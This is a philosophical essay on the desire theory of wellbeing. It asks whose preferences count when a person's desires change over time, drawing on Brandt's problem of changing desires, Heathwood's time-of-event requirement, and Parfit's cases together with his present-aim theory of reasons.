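# Whose preferences count when desires change over time

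## What it means for a desire to count, and when

When a person's old and new desires conflict, anyone trying to satisfy them has to decide which to serve. Philosophers treat this as a problem about wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2016) describes a woman who wants for years to go skydiving on her fortieth birthday but is strongly averse to jumping by the time the morning comes. We can call her Ruth and add a friend, not in Heathwood's version, who promised long ago to arrange the jump. The friend wants only to do right by Ruth, and he can either coax her to the airfield or cancel.

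In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) lists choosing a career, becoming a parent, falling ill, converting to a religion and growing old among the events that change what a person cares about. In each case, we can ask which of the person's desires count, meaning which of them affect what is good for the person or what anyone should do.

### Desires, preferences and fulfilment

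A desire is a favourable attitude to something for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will get one tea. Rival accounts define desire mainly by the pleasure one takes in the prospect of tea, or by tea's seeming good. Bykvist combines all three: to favour something in the fullest sense is to find the thought of it pleasant, to be disposed to bring it about and to see it as good. Ruth, on the morning of her birthday, is in the opposite state on all three points, which is what it means to disfavour something.

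The words "for its own sake" exclude desires for things wanted only as means. Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. She cancels the trip, the snow falls anyway, and it does her no good. If Ruth had wanted to jump only to impress a colleague who has since moved away, the jump would no longer serve its purpose, even though what she wants for its own sake had not changed. Her friend would then have no puzzle to solve.

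A person can also have a desire without feeling it. Someone may want new skates for two or three months but think of them only now and then. A desire can also affect what a person does more at some times than at others, even though the person cares just as much. The *Desire* entry gives the example of someone who is less ready to act for a child's welfare when he is sleepy or in low spirits. So the friend should make sure that Ruth's desire has really changed, and that she hasn't just slept badly.

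The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". A person can prefer one thing to another while liking both or disliking both. The stronger of two desires is usually taken to be the one a person would act on if she believed she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. Decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, have shown that a large enough set of pairwise preferences, in a minimally rational person, determines how strong each preference is. This works for desires a person has at the same time. But Ruth never chooses between her wish at thirty and her aversion at forty, so comparing their strengths takes a further assumption. Bykvist explicitly assumes that strengths are fully comparable across times, to keep the model simple.

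A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants happens, whether or not they feel satisfied or find out. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit supposes that his strongest desire is to solve a scientific problem, and that he wrongly believes he has solved it. Even if he is entirely content, his desire remains unfulfilled.

Ridding people of a desire does not fulfill it. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, distinguishes two senses in which a desire can be satisfied. In the first, its object comes about. In the second, which is often what people mean in everyday talk, the desire ends in the normal way, as hunger does when we eat. An insatiable eater gets the food he wants and goes on wanting, so his desire is satisfied only in the first sense. A pill that erases appetite ends the desire to eat but satisfies it in neither sense. Shaw recalls Wittgenstein's joke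 against Bertrand Russell that if a punch in the stomach takes away my wish for an apple, it does not follow that I wanted the punch.

### When a person has a desire, and what time it is about

Each of Ruth's desires about the jump has two dates, the date she has it and the date it is about. Bykvist calls an attitude synchronic when it is about the person's life at the time she has it, such as Ruth's aversion on her fortieth birthday to jumping that day. An attitude is diachronic when it is about the person's life at a different time, such as Ruth's wish at thirty about her fortieth birthday.

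Diachronic attitudes can also be about the past. In one of Bykvist's examples, depression keeps an artist from endorsing her life at the time, but in old age she comes to value what she achieved. If Ruth at fifty regrets having stayed on the ground, her regret is also a diachronic attitude.

The philosopher R. M. Hare used plainer names for the same division. Heathwood reports that Hare called preferences "now-for-now" or "then-for-then" when the two dates match, and "now-for-then" or "then-for-now" when they differ. Hare counted only preferences whose dates match, so on his view Ruth's now-for-then wish at thirty had no weight even while she had it.

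Bykvist's two terms apply to attitudes towards one's own life. Other desires also have two dates, when they are held and the time they are about. Parfit wants Venice never to be destroyed, and this desire is mostly about the time after his death.

### Desires that lapse and ideals that do not

People want some things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. Parfit gives the example of someone who now wants to swim when the Moon rises later, but only if they still want to then. He calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence, and says that it "can obviously be ignored once it is past". Many desires are like this, since people often want things because they expect to enjoy getting them or to be upset if they don't. Once the desire has gone, they can expect neither.

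Philosophers disagree about what happens to a conditional desire when its condition fails. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) gives the example of wanting an ice cream later "if I still feel like it". It reports Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's view that if the condition fails, the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled. They conclude that every desire has two parts, an object and a condition for the desire to apply at all. Shaw thinks this two-part structure is unnecessary and attributes the puzzle to a shift between different senses of "satisfied". The dispute makes little difference to a helper, who on either view doesn't have to fetch an ice cream for someone who has stopped wanting one.

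Other desires do not depend on the person still having them later. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed. He knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade, but he wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then. Desires about what happens after one's death are a still clearer case, at least for people who expect no afterlife, because they do not expect to have the desire when the time comes.

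Ideals are among the unconditional desires. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and lazy and hates both honesty and health. He takes this to be characteristic of ideals, which seems right, because someone who wanted to be honest only until she stopped caring about honesty would not have honesty as an ideal.

Shaw worries about the contrast between conditional and unconditional desires. If a conditional desire is one whose object the person wants only while the desire lasts, then every desire is conditional, because nobody wants a thing after ceasing to want it. Shaw would instead call a desire conditional if it gives nobody a reason once it is past. On this view, a woman's wish to have a certain song played at her funeral is not conditional, because it still gives her executor some reason to play it. But this proposal would settle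 by definition the disputed question of whether a past desire can give anyone a reason. Parfit has a better test. While he still has the desire, he asks himself whether he wants the thing to happen even if he later stops wanting it. This question concerns his present attitude to a possible future, and people can answer it either way.

Ruth's friend could have asked her at thirty whether she wanted to skydive only if she still wanted to when the time came. Heathwood presumes that the wish is conditional in this way, and for most people it probably would be. But Ruth might have said that she expected to lose her nerve and wanted to go regardless. In that case the wish did not depend on her still having it, and her friend has to decide whether a past desire counts.

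### Past, present, future or all

"Past", "present" and "future" are relative to the moment of decision, which for the friend is the morning of the birthday.

Suppose first that only past desires count. Then, if Ruth's old wish was unconditional, he should get her onto the plane, however she feels now. This answer has little appeal when stated so bluntly. It is more appealing in the case of a funeral, where relatives carry out wishes that the dead person can no longer have, although Heathwood doubts that they do so for the dead person's benefit.

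If only present desires count, he cancels. Heathwood finds it plausible that this is in Ruth's interest, no matter how long or how strongly she had wanted to jump, provided that she won't spend years afterwards wishing she had gone. But "present" could mean the time of the decision or the time of the event. If the decision came a month earlier, when the deposit was due, Ruth would still want to jump, but her friend, who knows her well, could see that she would hate the idea when the time came. Her desire at the time of the decision would favor paying, while her desire at the time of the event would favor not paying. Hare's then-for-then preferences correspond to the desire at the time of the event. The present-aim theory, which Parfit discusses, holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on their current aims, so it gives weight to the desire at the time of the decision.

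To count Ruth's future desires, her friend has to predict them. He should press her to go if she would spend years regretting that she stayed at home, and cancel if she would be relieved to have stayed. Heathwood allows that in the first case it might be in her interest to force herself to go, despite a strong aversion on the day. The prediction may also depend on what the friend does, since people who jump out of aeroplanes are sometimes glad afterwards for reasons they could not have had before.

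Finally, he can count all of her desires together. For Parfit, giving them equal weight would mean that no desire counts for less merely because it is not held now, though a weaker desire still counts for less than a stronger one. The result then depends on whether duration matters as well as strength. Suppose that, on a scale of ten, Ruth's wish had a strength of 4 and lasted ten years, while her aversion has a strength of 9 and lasts a week, after which she never thinks about the matter again. The aversion wins if only strength counts, but if strength is multiplied by years, the wish wins by 40 to less than 0.2. Parfit finds it plausible that a person's strongest desire over fifty years should outweigh the strongest desire of five minutes, but thinks the answer is unclear when the desires are weak.

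### Good for her, reasons for her, aims for her friend

Someone who says that only present desires count may be answering any of three easily confused questions, and the same answer need not be right for all of them.

One can ask what is good for Ruth, which is the question of wellbeing in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that one can ask this about a particular time or about a whole life. A terrifying experience at noon on her birthday might make that day worse for Ruth but her life better.

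A view about what is good for Ruth does not settle what she has reason to do. Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that theories of self-interest have no direct implications about rationality or reasons. They have such implications only when combined with a further principle, such as the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do what is best for them over their whole life. Someone who rejects that principle can accept that the jump would be best for Ruth without thinking it irrational for her to stay at home.

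The friend must also decide what to aim at on Ruth's behalf. The philosopher Stephen Darwall ties this closely to her good. He suggests that to contribute to a person's welfare is to be something one ought to want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her. But a friend may have to respect more than her welfare. Parfit observes that we may think it wrong to override someone's present desires and force on him what will be best for him, because doing so infringes his autonomy. He adds that this is compatible with giving present desires no extra weight when deciding what is best for him. So the friend might conclude that the jump would be good for Ruth, considering all her desires, and still cancel it because she is the one who has to get into the plane and she says no.

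The view of a person's good that makes timing so troublesome is the desire theory of wellbeing. In its simplest form, as Heathwood states it, what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and what is bad in itself for them is not getting it. The stronger the desire, the more its fulfilment benefits them and the more its frustration harms them. There are two ways of going from single desires to a whole life. One is to look at the person's desires about that life as a whole, and to say that the best life is the one he or she most wants to lead. The other is to add up:

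V = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Here V is the value of the life for the person, each s is the strength of a desire, and each f is +1 if that desire is fulfilled and −1 if it is frustrated. The two methods can give different results because a person may prefer a life with less fulfilment.

The theory is attractive partly because it is hard to see how Ruth could benefit from things that do not appeal to her and never will. Its main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and objective-list theories, on which things such as knowledge or friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit remarks that the question about past desires cannot arise on some versions of hedonism. Nobody can now improve the quality of a past experience, though it may still be possible to fulfil a past desire. The sum above does not include dates, so read literally it gives Ruth's wish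 at thirty the same standing as her aversion at forty. Richard Brandt, an early advocate of preference-based accounts of wellbeing, came to regard changing desires as the theory's fundamental difficulty.

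## Brandt's problem of changing desires and the claims of past desires

Brandt argued against the desire theory in "Two Concepts of Utility", an essay in Miller and Williams's collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982). Utilitarians judge acts and institutions by how much welfare they produce, so they have to say what welfare is. Brandt compares two candidates, happiness and the fulfilment of desires. By then the desire theory was popular with philosophers and economists. Brandt remarks that he once held it himself, citing a 1966 paper in a footnote.

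Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives a different chronology, placing Brandt's defence of the desire approach in his 1979 book, *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, and his change of mind in the 1982 essay. The change was probably more gradual. The essay relies on the 1979 book for parts of its case for happiness, and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, cites pages of the book that already discuss what fulfilment is and how long desires last. All but one of the essays in the 1982 collection grew out of a conference in May 1978, so Brandt may have had his doubts before the book appeared. Heathwood's wording is also firmer than Brandt's. Heathwood says Brandt found an "irremediable defect" in the desire approach and abandoned it altogether, whereas Brandt says that none of its versions is very attractive and closes his main argument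 with "Perhaps the despised happiness theory is not so bad after all."

### The argument

The best-known illustration is Heathwood's. Suppose a man we can call Frank has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his tastes change, and he now wants easy listening and will go on wanting it. His wife is choosing the music and wants only what is good for him.

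Brandt's argument, which he makes with a different example, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who wants to maximise a person's welfare needs a definition of welfare that settles, given all the facts, which of two acts would produce more of it.
2. If welfare is the fulfilment of desires, an event adds to it just by being what the person wants.
3. People can want an event at one time and be indifferent or averse to it at another, and the strength of their desire can vary too.
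4. The desire theory therefore needs a rule about which times count.
5. Every rule on offer is artificial or has results that are hard to believe.

Brandt's problem arises even if the helper has a complete record of everything a person will ever want for its own sake, with a number for the strength of each desire at each moment. (The numbers could come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method, which measures the strength of a preference by the gambles a person would accept.) With this record, the helper could rank whole possible lives by what the person wants at any one moment. The problem is that rankings from different moments can disagree.

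A desire theorist could resist the second premise by adding that an event benefits people only if it also pleases them. Frank's old wish would then not count, since rock no longer pleases him. Brandt mentions this addition, but it brings the theory close to hedonism. The fifth premise is more natural to attack. Brandt argues for it by elimination, so one defensible rule would answer him.

### Testing the rules

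Brandt's own example is a present for his son's twentieth birthday. The son has recently taken up Greek and would like a Greek lexicon, but for the same money Brandt could buy him a ten-speed bicycle. From age six to eighteen, the son's desire for a bicycle has a strength of 10, and he has no interest in a lexicon. From nineteen until some time after twenty, his desire for the lexicon has a strength of 15 and his desire for the bicycle a strength of 5. After that, his desire for the lexicon falls to 1 and his desire for the bicycle stays at 5. Brandt doesn't do the sums, but we can if we suppose the son's enthusiasm for Greek ends at twenty-one and he lives to eighty.

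| Desires that count | Lexicon | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| All, over the whole life (strength × years) | 89 | 435 |
| All from the birthday onwards (strength × years) | 74 | 300 |
| Only those on the birthday (strength) | 15 | 5 |

So the choice of present depends on the choice of rule. Even the result in the last row is open to doubt. The son wants to own a lexicon and look up words in it, not just to receive it, and he would own it for years. Brandt suggests that we might have to average the desire over the whole time the son owns the present. If he keeps it for sixty years, the lexicon averages about 1.2 and the bicycle 5, so the bicycle is the better present after all.

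The first rule adds up a desire's strength over all the years the person has it. Suppose that Frank wanted rock from the age of ten until he was fifty, and has wanted easy listening just as strongly since then. Under this rule, easy listening can overtake rock only if he lives past ninety. It would be very strange if his wife had to estimate his life expectancy before choosing the music. Brandt objects that the sum counts years in which the person never thought about the matter. But he grants that duration matters somewhat, because we think the lexicon is a better present if the son stays glad of it for five years rather than a day.

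If we went only by the longest-held desire, Frank would also get rock and roll. As Heathwood puts it, we would "force-feed people things they no longer want". Any new taste would count for less than an old one, possibly for decades.

Going by the strongest desire is no better. If Frank's wish for rock peaked at nineteen, when he played in a band, that peak could settle what he has to listen to at fifty. Brandt also gives a case against this rule. A couple badly want an expensive wedding, both while planning it and on the day, but for years afterwards they wish they had spent the money on something durable. If no single later regret is as strong as their wish on the day, the rule favours the wedding and ignores the years of regret. Brandt thinks a definition of welfare should not leave out such later desires.

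Following the latest desire seems right for Frank, who would get easy listening. But "latest" can mean the latest so far or the last in the person's life. Against the first reading, Heathwood describes a man who wants to play pushpin, a simple game, for one more day and will then want poetry for the rest of his life. We can permanently give him one or the other. His latest desire so far is for pushpin, but pushpin would be a bad choice. Against the second reading, Brandt imagines that we give someone a thing he is glad to have for many years. Near the end of his life, the person wishes intensely that he had never had it and had lived a spartan life of intellectual achievement. Brandt does not believe that we made a mistake in giving it to him.

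A more cautious rule would ignore past desires and add up the present and future ones. That is close to how people behave, since nobody choosing a gift for a twenty-year-old asks what he wanted when he was eight. But a desire theorist needs a reason for treating past desires differently. The hedonist's reason, that past experiences can't be changed, doesn't work here, because Frank's wife can still fulfil a wish he had last year by playing the record.

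Brandt adds a case from Parfit and the philosopher James Griffin. A sceptic who has rebelled against a religious upbringing does not want, for most of his life, anyone to call a priest when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. If past desires count for nothing, we should send for the priest. Brandt says only that some people will be uncomfortable with this conclusion. He notes that they could avoid it by saying the dying man's request is not "ideal", meaning he would not make it if he were well informed and thinking clearly.

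Brandt expects people to sympathize most with the rule that the helper should go by what the person wants at the time of the decision. This rule lets the person decide how much his own past and future should matter. But it doesn't help if he wants his desires fulfilled as far as possible over his whole life, because he then has to solve Brandt's problem before he can tell the helper what he prefers.

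These objections vary in strength. Frank's party and the pushpin case look like counterexamples to the rules they target. People disagree about the deathbed case, and calling a sum artificial does not show that it gives the wrong answer. Brandt also says little about the rule that counts desires at the time of the event, which is roughly the rule Heathwood later defends.

### Why Brandt turned to happiness

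If we aim to make a person happy, changes in his desires affect what will do so, but they don't seem to raise a question about which moments to count. On Brandt's definition, a person enjoys an experience if it makes him want to continue or repeat it for its own sake, and the more strongly he wants to continue it, the more pleasant it is. To compare two acts, we ask how much happier he would be at each future moment of his life if we did one rather than the other. We plot the differences as a curve that runs above the line when the first act is better and below it when the second is, and we choose the act with the larger area. Frank's wife should therefore play whatever he will enjoy more, counting any pleasure he takes in anticipating or remembering the party.

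Brandt had other reasons too. Many philosophers have thought that only experiences can be worth having for their own sake. He also believed that all our desires for things in themselves come from past pleasures or associations with them, and he noticed that getting what one wants is often a poor way to become happy. For example, a boy who hears his parents pity the neighbours because their son repairs motorcycles may work hard to avoid such a job, then find little enjoyment in having avoided it and miss the career that would have suited him.

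Brandt saw that a desire theorist could accuse him of holding a desire theory himself, since he defines pleasure by what people want. He replied that he values an experience because the person wants it to continue, not because the person wanted it, though he admitted that this was a fine distinction. It seems to me that he still needed a rule about timing, and the one he chose counts only what a person wants during an experience, about that experience. Robert McNaughton had instead proposed measuring happiness by which of two experiences a person prefers, without specifying when the person has the preference. Brandt objected that such preferences change, since seasickness seems less bad when one is thinking about another voyage than it did at sea.

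A drawback of Brandt's rule is that it leaves out everything the person doesn't experience. Later regrets count only if they hurt, so the expensive wedding was no mistake if the couple never look back on it. Someone who enjoys a conversation because he wrongly thinks the other person respects him is as well off, while the illusion lasts, as if the respect were real. Brandt was willing to adjust his rule for enjoyments that rest on false beliefs, so he called the simple version a first approximation.

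### Wanting something and getting it at the same time

Heathwood thinks that the desire theory can solve the problem. He proposes that an event counts as fulfilling a desire only if it happens while the person has that desire. Frank should have easy listening, because that is what he wants while the music is playing. The other man should have poetry, because he will get what he wants at the time, year after year, which far outweighs one day without pushpin. Heathwood prefers this to the more popular remedy of counting only ideal desires, in the hope that they never change. He points out that a fully informed person can coherently change his mind about what he wants for its own sake.

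Brandt considered counting only desires held at the time of the event, but objected that this leaves out regret and gladness afterwards. Heathwood admits that he has not made clear how his proposal treats desires about other times, so it is hard to tell whether Brandt's objection applies to it. If such desires can qualify, the original problem returns. At thirty, Frank wanted rock at fifty, and if his wife is going to play it, it was already true at thirty that he would get it. The same goes for every other year in which he had the wish, so forty years of wanting rock come back into the sum. If desires about other times never qualify, Frank's party is no longer a problem, but the couple's years of regret about their wedding count for nothing, as Brandt objected.

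Heathwood doesn't try to settle this, because he prefers another version of the theory. On that version, people are better off when they want something and believe they are getting it, whatever time the desire is about. Frank benefits at thirty from believing that he will have rock at his party, and in the final week from believing that he will have easy listening. His wife can give him both benefits without lying to him. But Heathwood also argues that pleasure just is wanting something and believing that one has it, so that his preferred desire theory is a form of hedonism. This puts him much nearer to Brandt than his criticism suggests. Readers who want a desire theory that differs from hedonism have to return to the plain requirement that desire and object coincide in time.

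That requirement has trouble with desires that are unstable but don't disappear. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, discusses a simple version on which the benefit of getting something depends on how strongly one wants it at that moment. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist far more strongly than a writer wants, on an ordinary day, to finish a book she has worked on for years. The simple version implies that the driver gains more from shouting than the writer does from finishing. It also implies that if the writer's desire weakens in the last few minutes, finishing the book is worth much less to her than it would have been that morning.

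One reply is that a desire can feel strong without being strong. People forget that they want to pay off a credit card and rarely feel their desire to keep their jobs, but they still have these desires. Perhaps the writer's desire is really the stronger of the two. Mariqueo-Russell accepts the distinction but thinks it only makes the bad cases rarer, because the real strength of a desire can still rise and fall.

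Another difficulty arises if a desire's strength changes while the person is getting what he wants. Heathwood has suggested treating desires as lasting only for instants or very short intervals, each with its own strength. Mariqueo-Russell works out what would follow if the intervals were a second long. Someone who wants to play football for ninety minutes would have 5,400 fulfilled desires, whereas someone who wants to reach the summit of Everest would have one, at the moment of arrival. The climber may be glad for years afterwards that she got there, which would narrow the gap. But if the world ends just after she arrives, the footballer would have done far better.

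Mariqueo-Russell proposes instead that the benefit of fulfilling a desire depends on the desire's average strength over its lifetime and grows with how long the person has had it, though each extra year adds less than the one before. This handles the cases of the driver and the writer well, but it is less helpful in Frank's. Without a requirement that desire and object coincide, the long wish for rock would probably prevail again, so the case that started the dispute still needs that requirement. The average also covers the whole life of a desire, including any part that comes after the event. A wish that starts weak and triples in strength by the time the person gets what he wants has the same value as one that starts strong and fades to a third. Mariqueo-Russell replies that growing desires tend to feel better to fulfil, and that people usually want that good feeling as well.

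### Desires that have lapsed

Under the plain requirement, a desire that a person has lost does not count when its object comes about. To test this, we need desires that were not conditional on the person continuing to have them, such as those in Parfit's cases.

Parfit's wish for the success of the stranger on the train is a good example of an unconditional desire that lapses. In a later version of the case, which Heathwood quotes, the stranger has what people believe to be a fatal disease and recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit finds it implausible that her recovery makes his own life go better. It would be just as implausible if he still cared about her, so the case doesn't show whether lapsed desires count. It suggests instead that the desire theory should consider only desires about one's own life, a version Parfit calls the Success Theory.

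Parfit's Venice example is a better test. He imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who save it. He works for the city and regularly pays into a preservation fund. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If desires count according to their strength and duration, regardless of when he has them, his present and future desires may together weigh less than the two he has lost. It would then be worse for him to stop paying, even though he does not want to pay and never will again.

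In the last of his cases, Parfit most wanted to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if his desires later changed. As an older man he has no desire to write poems, though he thinks no less of poetry. If past desires count as much as present ones, he has a strong reason to write some. Parfit says most of us would find this hard to believe, and he is surely right. He uses these cases against the self-interest theory, but they are just as much a problem for anyone who thinks that all of a person's desires bear equally on what is good for him.

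Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that people who change their preferences may keep the old ones in a weaker form. If Frank still has a faint wish for rock, his wife is weighing a weak present desire against a strong one and does not need a theory about past desires. This may explain some of the appeal of the Venice case, because it is hard to imagine someone who has worked for a city for fifty years and is now wholly indifferent to it. It does not apply to the poet, since Parfit stipulates that the poet no longer has even the slightest desire to write.

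### Whether a change of mind cancels a desire

Parfit considers a reply that would justify ignoring lost desires without appealing to the fact that they are past. People often lose a desire because they changed their minds about what is worth wanting. Someone who once longed for a title and now thinks titles are silly can reasonably disregard the old longing, because it depended on a judgement he now rejects. The reply also explains why many people respect the wishes of the dead, who stopped having desires without changing their minds.

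This is plausible, but it covers only desires that depend on a judgement of value, and people lose many desires in other ways. No one has time to care about everything worth caring about, so a person's concern can move from one thing to another without any thought that the new one is better. The poet has not changed his mind about poetry, and Frank may not have changed his mind about rock and roll either, if he just doesn't feel like hearing it any more. The reply therefore gives no reason to ignore either old wish, although both are among those it seems most natural to ignore.

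Whether a later desire cancels an earlier one also depends on the kind of change. Parfit notes that in a minority of cases we regard a change of mind as a corruption, and remarks that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their selected poems. The sceptic had seen his own deathbed change of mind this way before it happened. To tell whether his request for a priest cancels his earlier wish, we must decide whether he has seen something new or merely become frightened.

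There is a further problem if the question is what is good for the person. Parfit distinguishes what someone has most reason to do from what it is rational to do given his beliefs. It may be rational to drink a glass of wine if one doesn't know it is poisoned. Parfit discusses the change of mind in terms of what is rational given the person's beliefs. If a woman mistakenly decides that her life's work was worthless, it may be rational for her to abandon it, but it doesn't follow that its success would do nothing for her. That conclusion requires the further premise that a person's latest judgement determines what is good for her, which is close to the rule about latest desires that Brandt had already found inadequate.

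### Giving past desires some weight

If neither the passing of time nor a change of mind cancels a desire, one could accept that past desires count. Rønnow-Rasmussen tests this with a man called Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling. She recently changed her mind and now wants him to sell, though less strongly than she used to oppose it. If her old preference counts in full, Tom should keep the house. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it counterintuitive to make someone feel frustrated now for the sake of a preference she no longer has. Tom might have other reasons to hesitate, such as a suspicion that his sister will change her mind again, but these concern her present and future desires.

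One could give past desires less weight, but Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that nobody has given a good reason for this. If what matters is that people get what they want, and a past desire can still be fulfilled, it isn't obvious why its age should make it count for less. One could avoid the question by valuing only the pleasure that comes with fulfilment, but then a father's wish that his daughters be happy, whether or not he ever hears about it, would count only when its fulfilment gave him pleasure.

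According to Mariqueo-Russell, Bykvist argued in 2003 that a preference has moral significance only if it exists at the same time as its object, and tentatively added that it matters more the longer the person has had it. This rule excludes Frank's old wish for rock because he doesn't have it during the party. It would exclude any later wish that they had played rock for the same reason, so it treats past and future desires alike. If Parfit's donor had gone on caring about Venice, his fifty years of caring would have made its rescue more significant, but they add nothing once he stops caring. The rule therefore gives no weight to lost desires, and it has the same difficulty with regret as Heathwood's.

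The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives the past a larger role. Mariqueo-Russell lists him among those who think that fulfilling a desire can benefit people even after they have lost it. Dorsey argues that people can benefit their past selves, and that how much this matters depends on the kind of benefit. He thinks it is reasonable to favour the present and future for some goods, but that prudence should be neutral about time when it comes to the success or failure of long-term projects. Roughly, he argues that anyone who starts a long project relies on a later self to carry it on, and that someone who expects this of his future self ought to be willing to do the same for his past self.

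This would explain why the donor's past desire about Venice has a stronger claim than the boy's desire to be a poet. The donor has done fifty years of work, and what he does now can help determine whether it succeeds. The boy may have done nothing that a few poems in middle age would complete, and Frank's wish for rock was hardly a project at all.

But the appeal to expectations seems to me weaker than the appeal to finished work. The donor at thirty may have counted on the donor at eighty to keep paying, but he couldn't ask his older self, and people don't usually acquire obligations just because someone else was counting on them. If the expectation was unreasonable, fairness to his past self hardly requires him to honour it. And even if the project's success would be good for him, it may benefit him much less than pursuing his new passion in the years he has left. On Dorsey's view he has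 a reason to continue, but showing that he would be foolish to stop would take a further argument.

### The desires of the dead

People who would ignore Frank's old wish often hesitate to ignore the wishes of the dead, perhaps because a dead person has no present desires that compete with the old ones. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, caring about it to the end, and dying before a flood destroys the city. On the Success Theory, the flood makes it true that his life went less well than people had thought, because his life's work was in vain. If he had wanted Venice to survive but done nothing to save it, the flood would make no difference to how well his life went.

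Parfit thinks one can defend either this claim or its denial. He adds that it is hard to see why anyone would deny it without assuming that nothing can be bad for people unless it affects their experience. But someone could also deny it on the ground that a desire and its object must exist at the same time, so the flood comes too late, when the desire no longer exists. That person could still consistently hold that it would have been bad for Parfit if Venice had been lost during his lifetime and his friends had kept the news from him.

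Brandt has no inclination to promote the welfare of the dead, and he explains our respect for their wishes differently. Living people want to control what happens to their property after they die, and a law that enforces wills gives them that control. The moral rule that we should take some notice of what a dead person wanted may serve the living in a similar way. This explains much of what people do about wills and funerals without assuming that the dead benefit. It works less well for a private promise to a dying friend when nobody else will ever learn whether the survivor kept it. Breaking that promise would not weaken anyone's confidence in the practice, but many people would still think it wronged the friend. They might be right even if it did the friend no harm.

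Those who think that the dead do benefit face the awkward question of how much. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks us to choose which of two worlds should go on existing. One contains living beings who get the pleasures they want. In the other, everybody has died, but the things they wanted to exist are still there. If past desires count in full and the dead wanted these things strongly enough, we should keep the second world. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this counterintuitive, as most people would. A defender of posthumous benefits could avoid this conclusion by giving the wishes of the dead less weight than those of the living, but would then have to explain why death should reduce the weight of a wish its holder never gave up.

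## Parfit's case for acting on present aims

Brandt and his critics disagree about which desires affect how well a person's life goes. In chapters 6 to 8 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks which desires give a person reasons to act, and answers that it is mainly the desires the person has at the time. He thinks most people have assumed for more than two thousand years that it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself, and his answer contradicts that assumption. In his view, religion helped protect it, because people who expect punishment after death for wrongdoing never have to choose between morality and their own interests.

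### Two theories about reasons

On the self-interest theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life. The theory leaves open what is best for a person, so hedonists and objective-list theorists can accept it. If we combine it with the desire theory of wellbeing, a person should do what will best fulfil all his desires throughout his life. A desire he will have at seventy then counts as much as an equally strong one he has today. He may discount the future desire because he is unsure he will have it, but not because it is far away.

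On the present-aim theory, his reasons depend on the aims he has when he acts. Parfit distinguishes three versions.

On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his desires as they are, not counting desires for things he wants only as a means. Stronger desires count for more, though several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest. This version allows no criticism of what people want as an end. David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger.

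Under the deliberative version, a person's reasons depend instead on what he would want, at the time of acting, if he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. Someone who wants to marry a woman whose character he has badly misjudged may then have no reason to go ahead.

The critical version, which Parfit prefers, adds that some desires are irrational in themselves, even in people who know the facts and think clearly. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. A deliberative theorist might say that nobody who thought clearly would have this preference. If that is true by definition, the theorist has decided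 which desires are irrational without saying so. If it is a prediction, it may be false, and even if true, it doesn't explain what is wrong with the preference.

The critical version can also require people to have certain desires. If everyone ought rationally to care about the needs of others, a person has a reason to help someone in need even if he doesn't want to. Parfit admits that, with suitable additions, every possible theory of rationality is a form of the critical version. To get the self-interest theory, for example, we add that everyone must care most about his own interests. Parfit regards this breadth as a strength, because it makes clear what defenders of self-interest have to defend.

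The present-aim theory allows people to care about more than how they feel now, because a present desire can be about the distant future. Suppose that someone in agony can either endure it for one more minute, after which it will stop for ever, or press a button that stops the pain at once but brings it back a few minutes later for fifty years. If only his present state of mind mattered, he should press the button, which Parfit calls absurd. The present-aim theory doesn't imply this, because nearly everyone in that position wants now not to spend fifty years in agony. The critical version of the theory can require equal concern for every part of one's future, so long as this concern doesn't have to override all others.

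### The argument from other worthwhile aims

Parfit first argues against the self-interest theory without mentioning time. He imagines choosing to die painfully in order to save several other people. He knows the facts, and this is what he most wants to do. If he let the others die, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. His choice is therefore irrational according to the self-interest theory. He replies that a desire to help others, when helping is admirable or a duty, is no less rational than a desire to promote one's own interests. He would say the same of an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece or a scientist's desire to make a fundamental discovery. If a clear-headed person most wants to fulfil such a desire, it is hard to see how acting on it could be irrational.

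Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, finds this convincing and agrees with Parfit that it is the best of his objections. He also reports Parfit's later remark that it "hardly deserves the name" of argument, because it is such a simple appeal to intuition. Someone who believes that nothing is as rational as self-interest will disagree. But few people think the rescuer has reasoned wrongly, and that seems enough to put the burden of proof on those who do.

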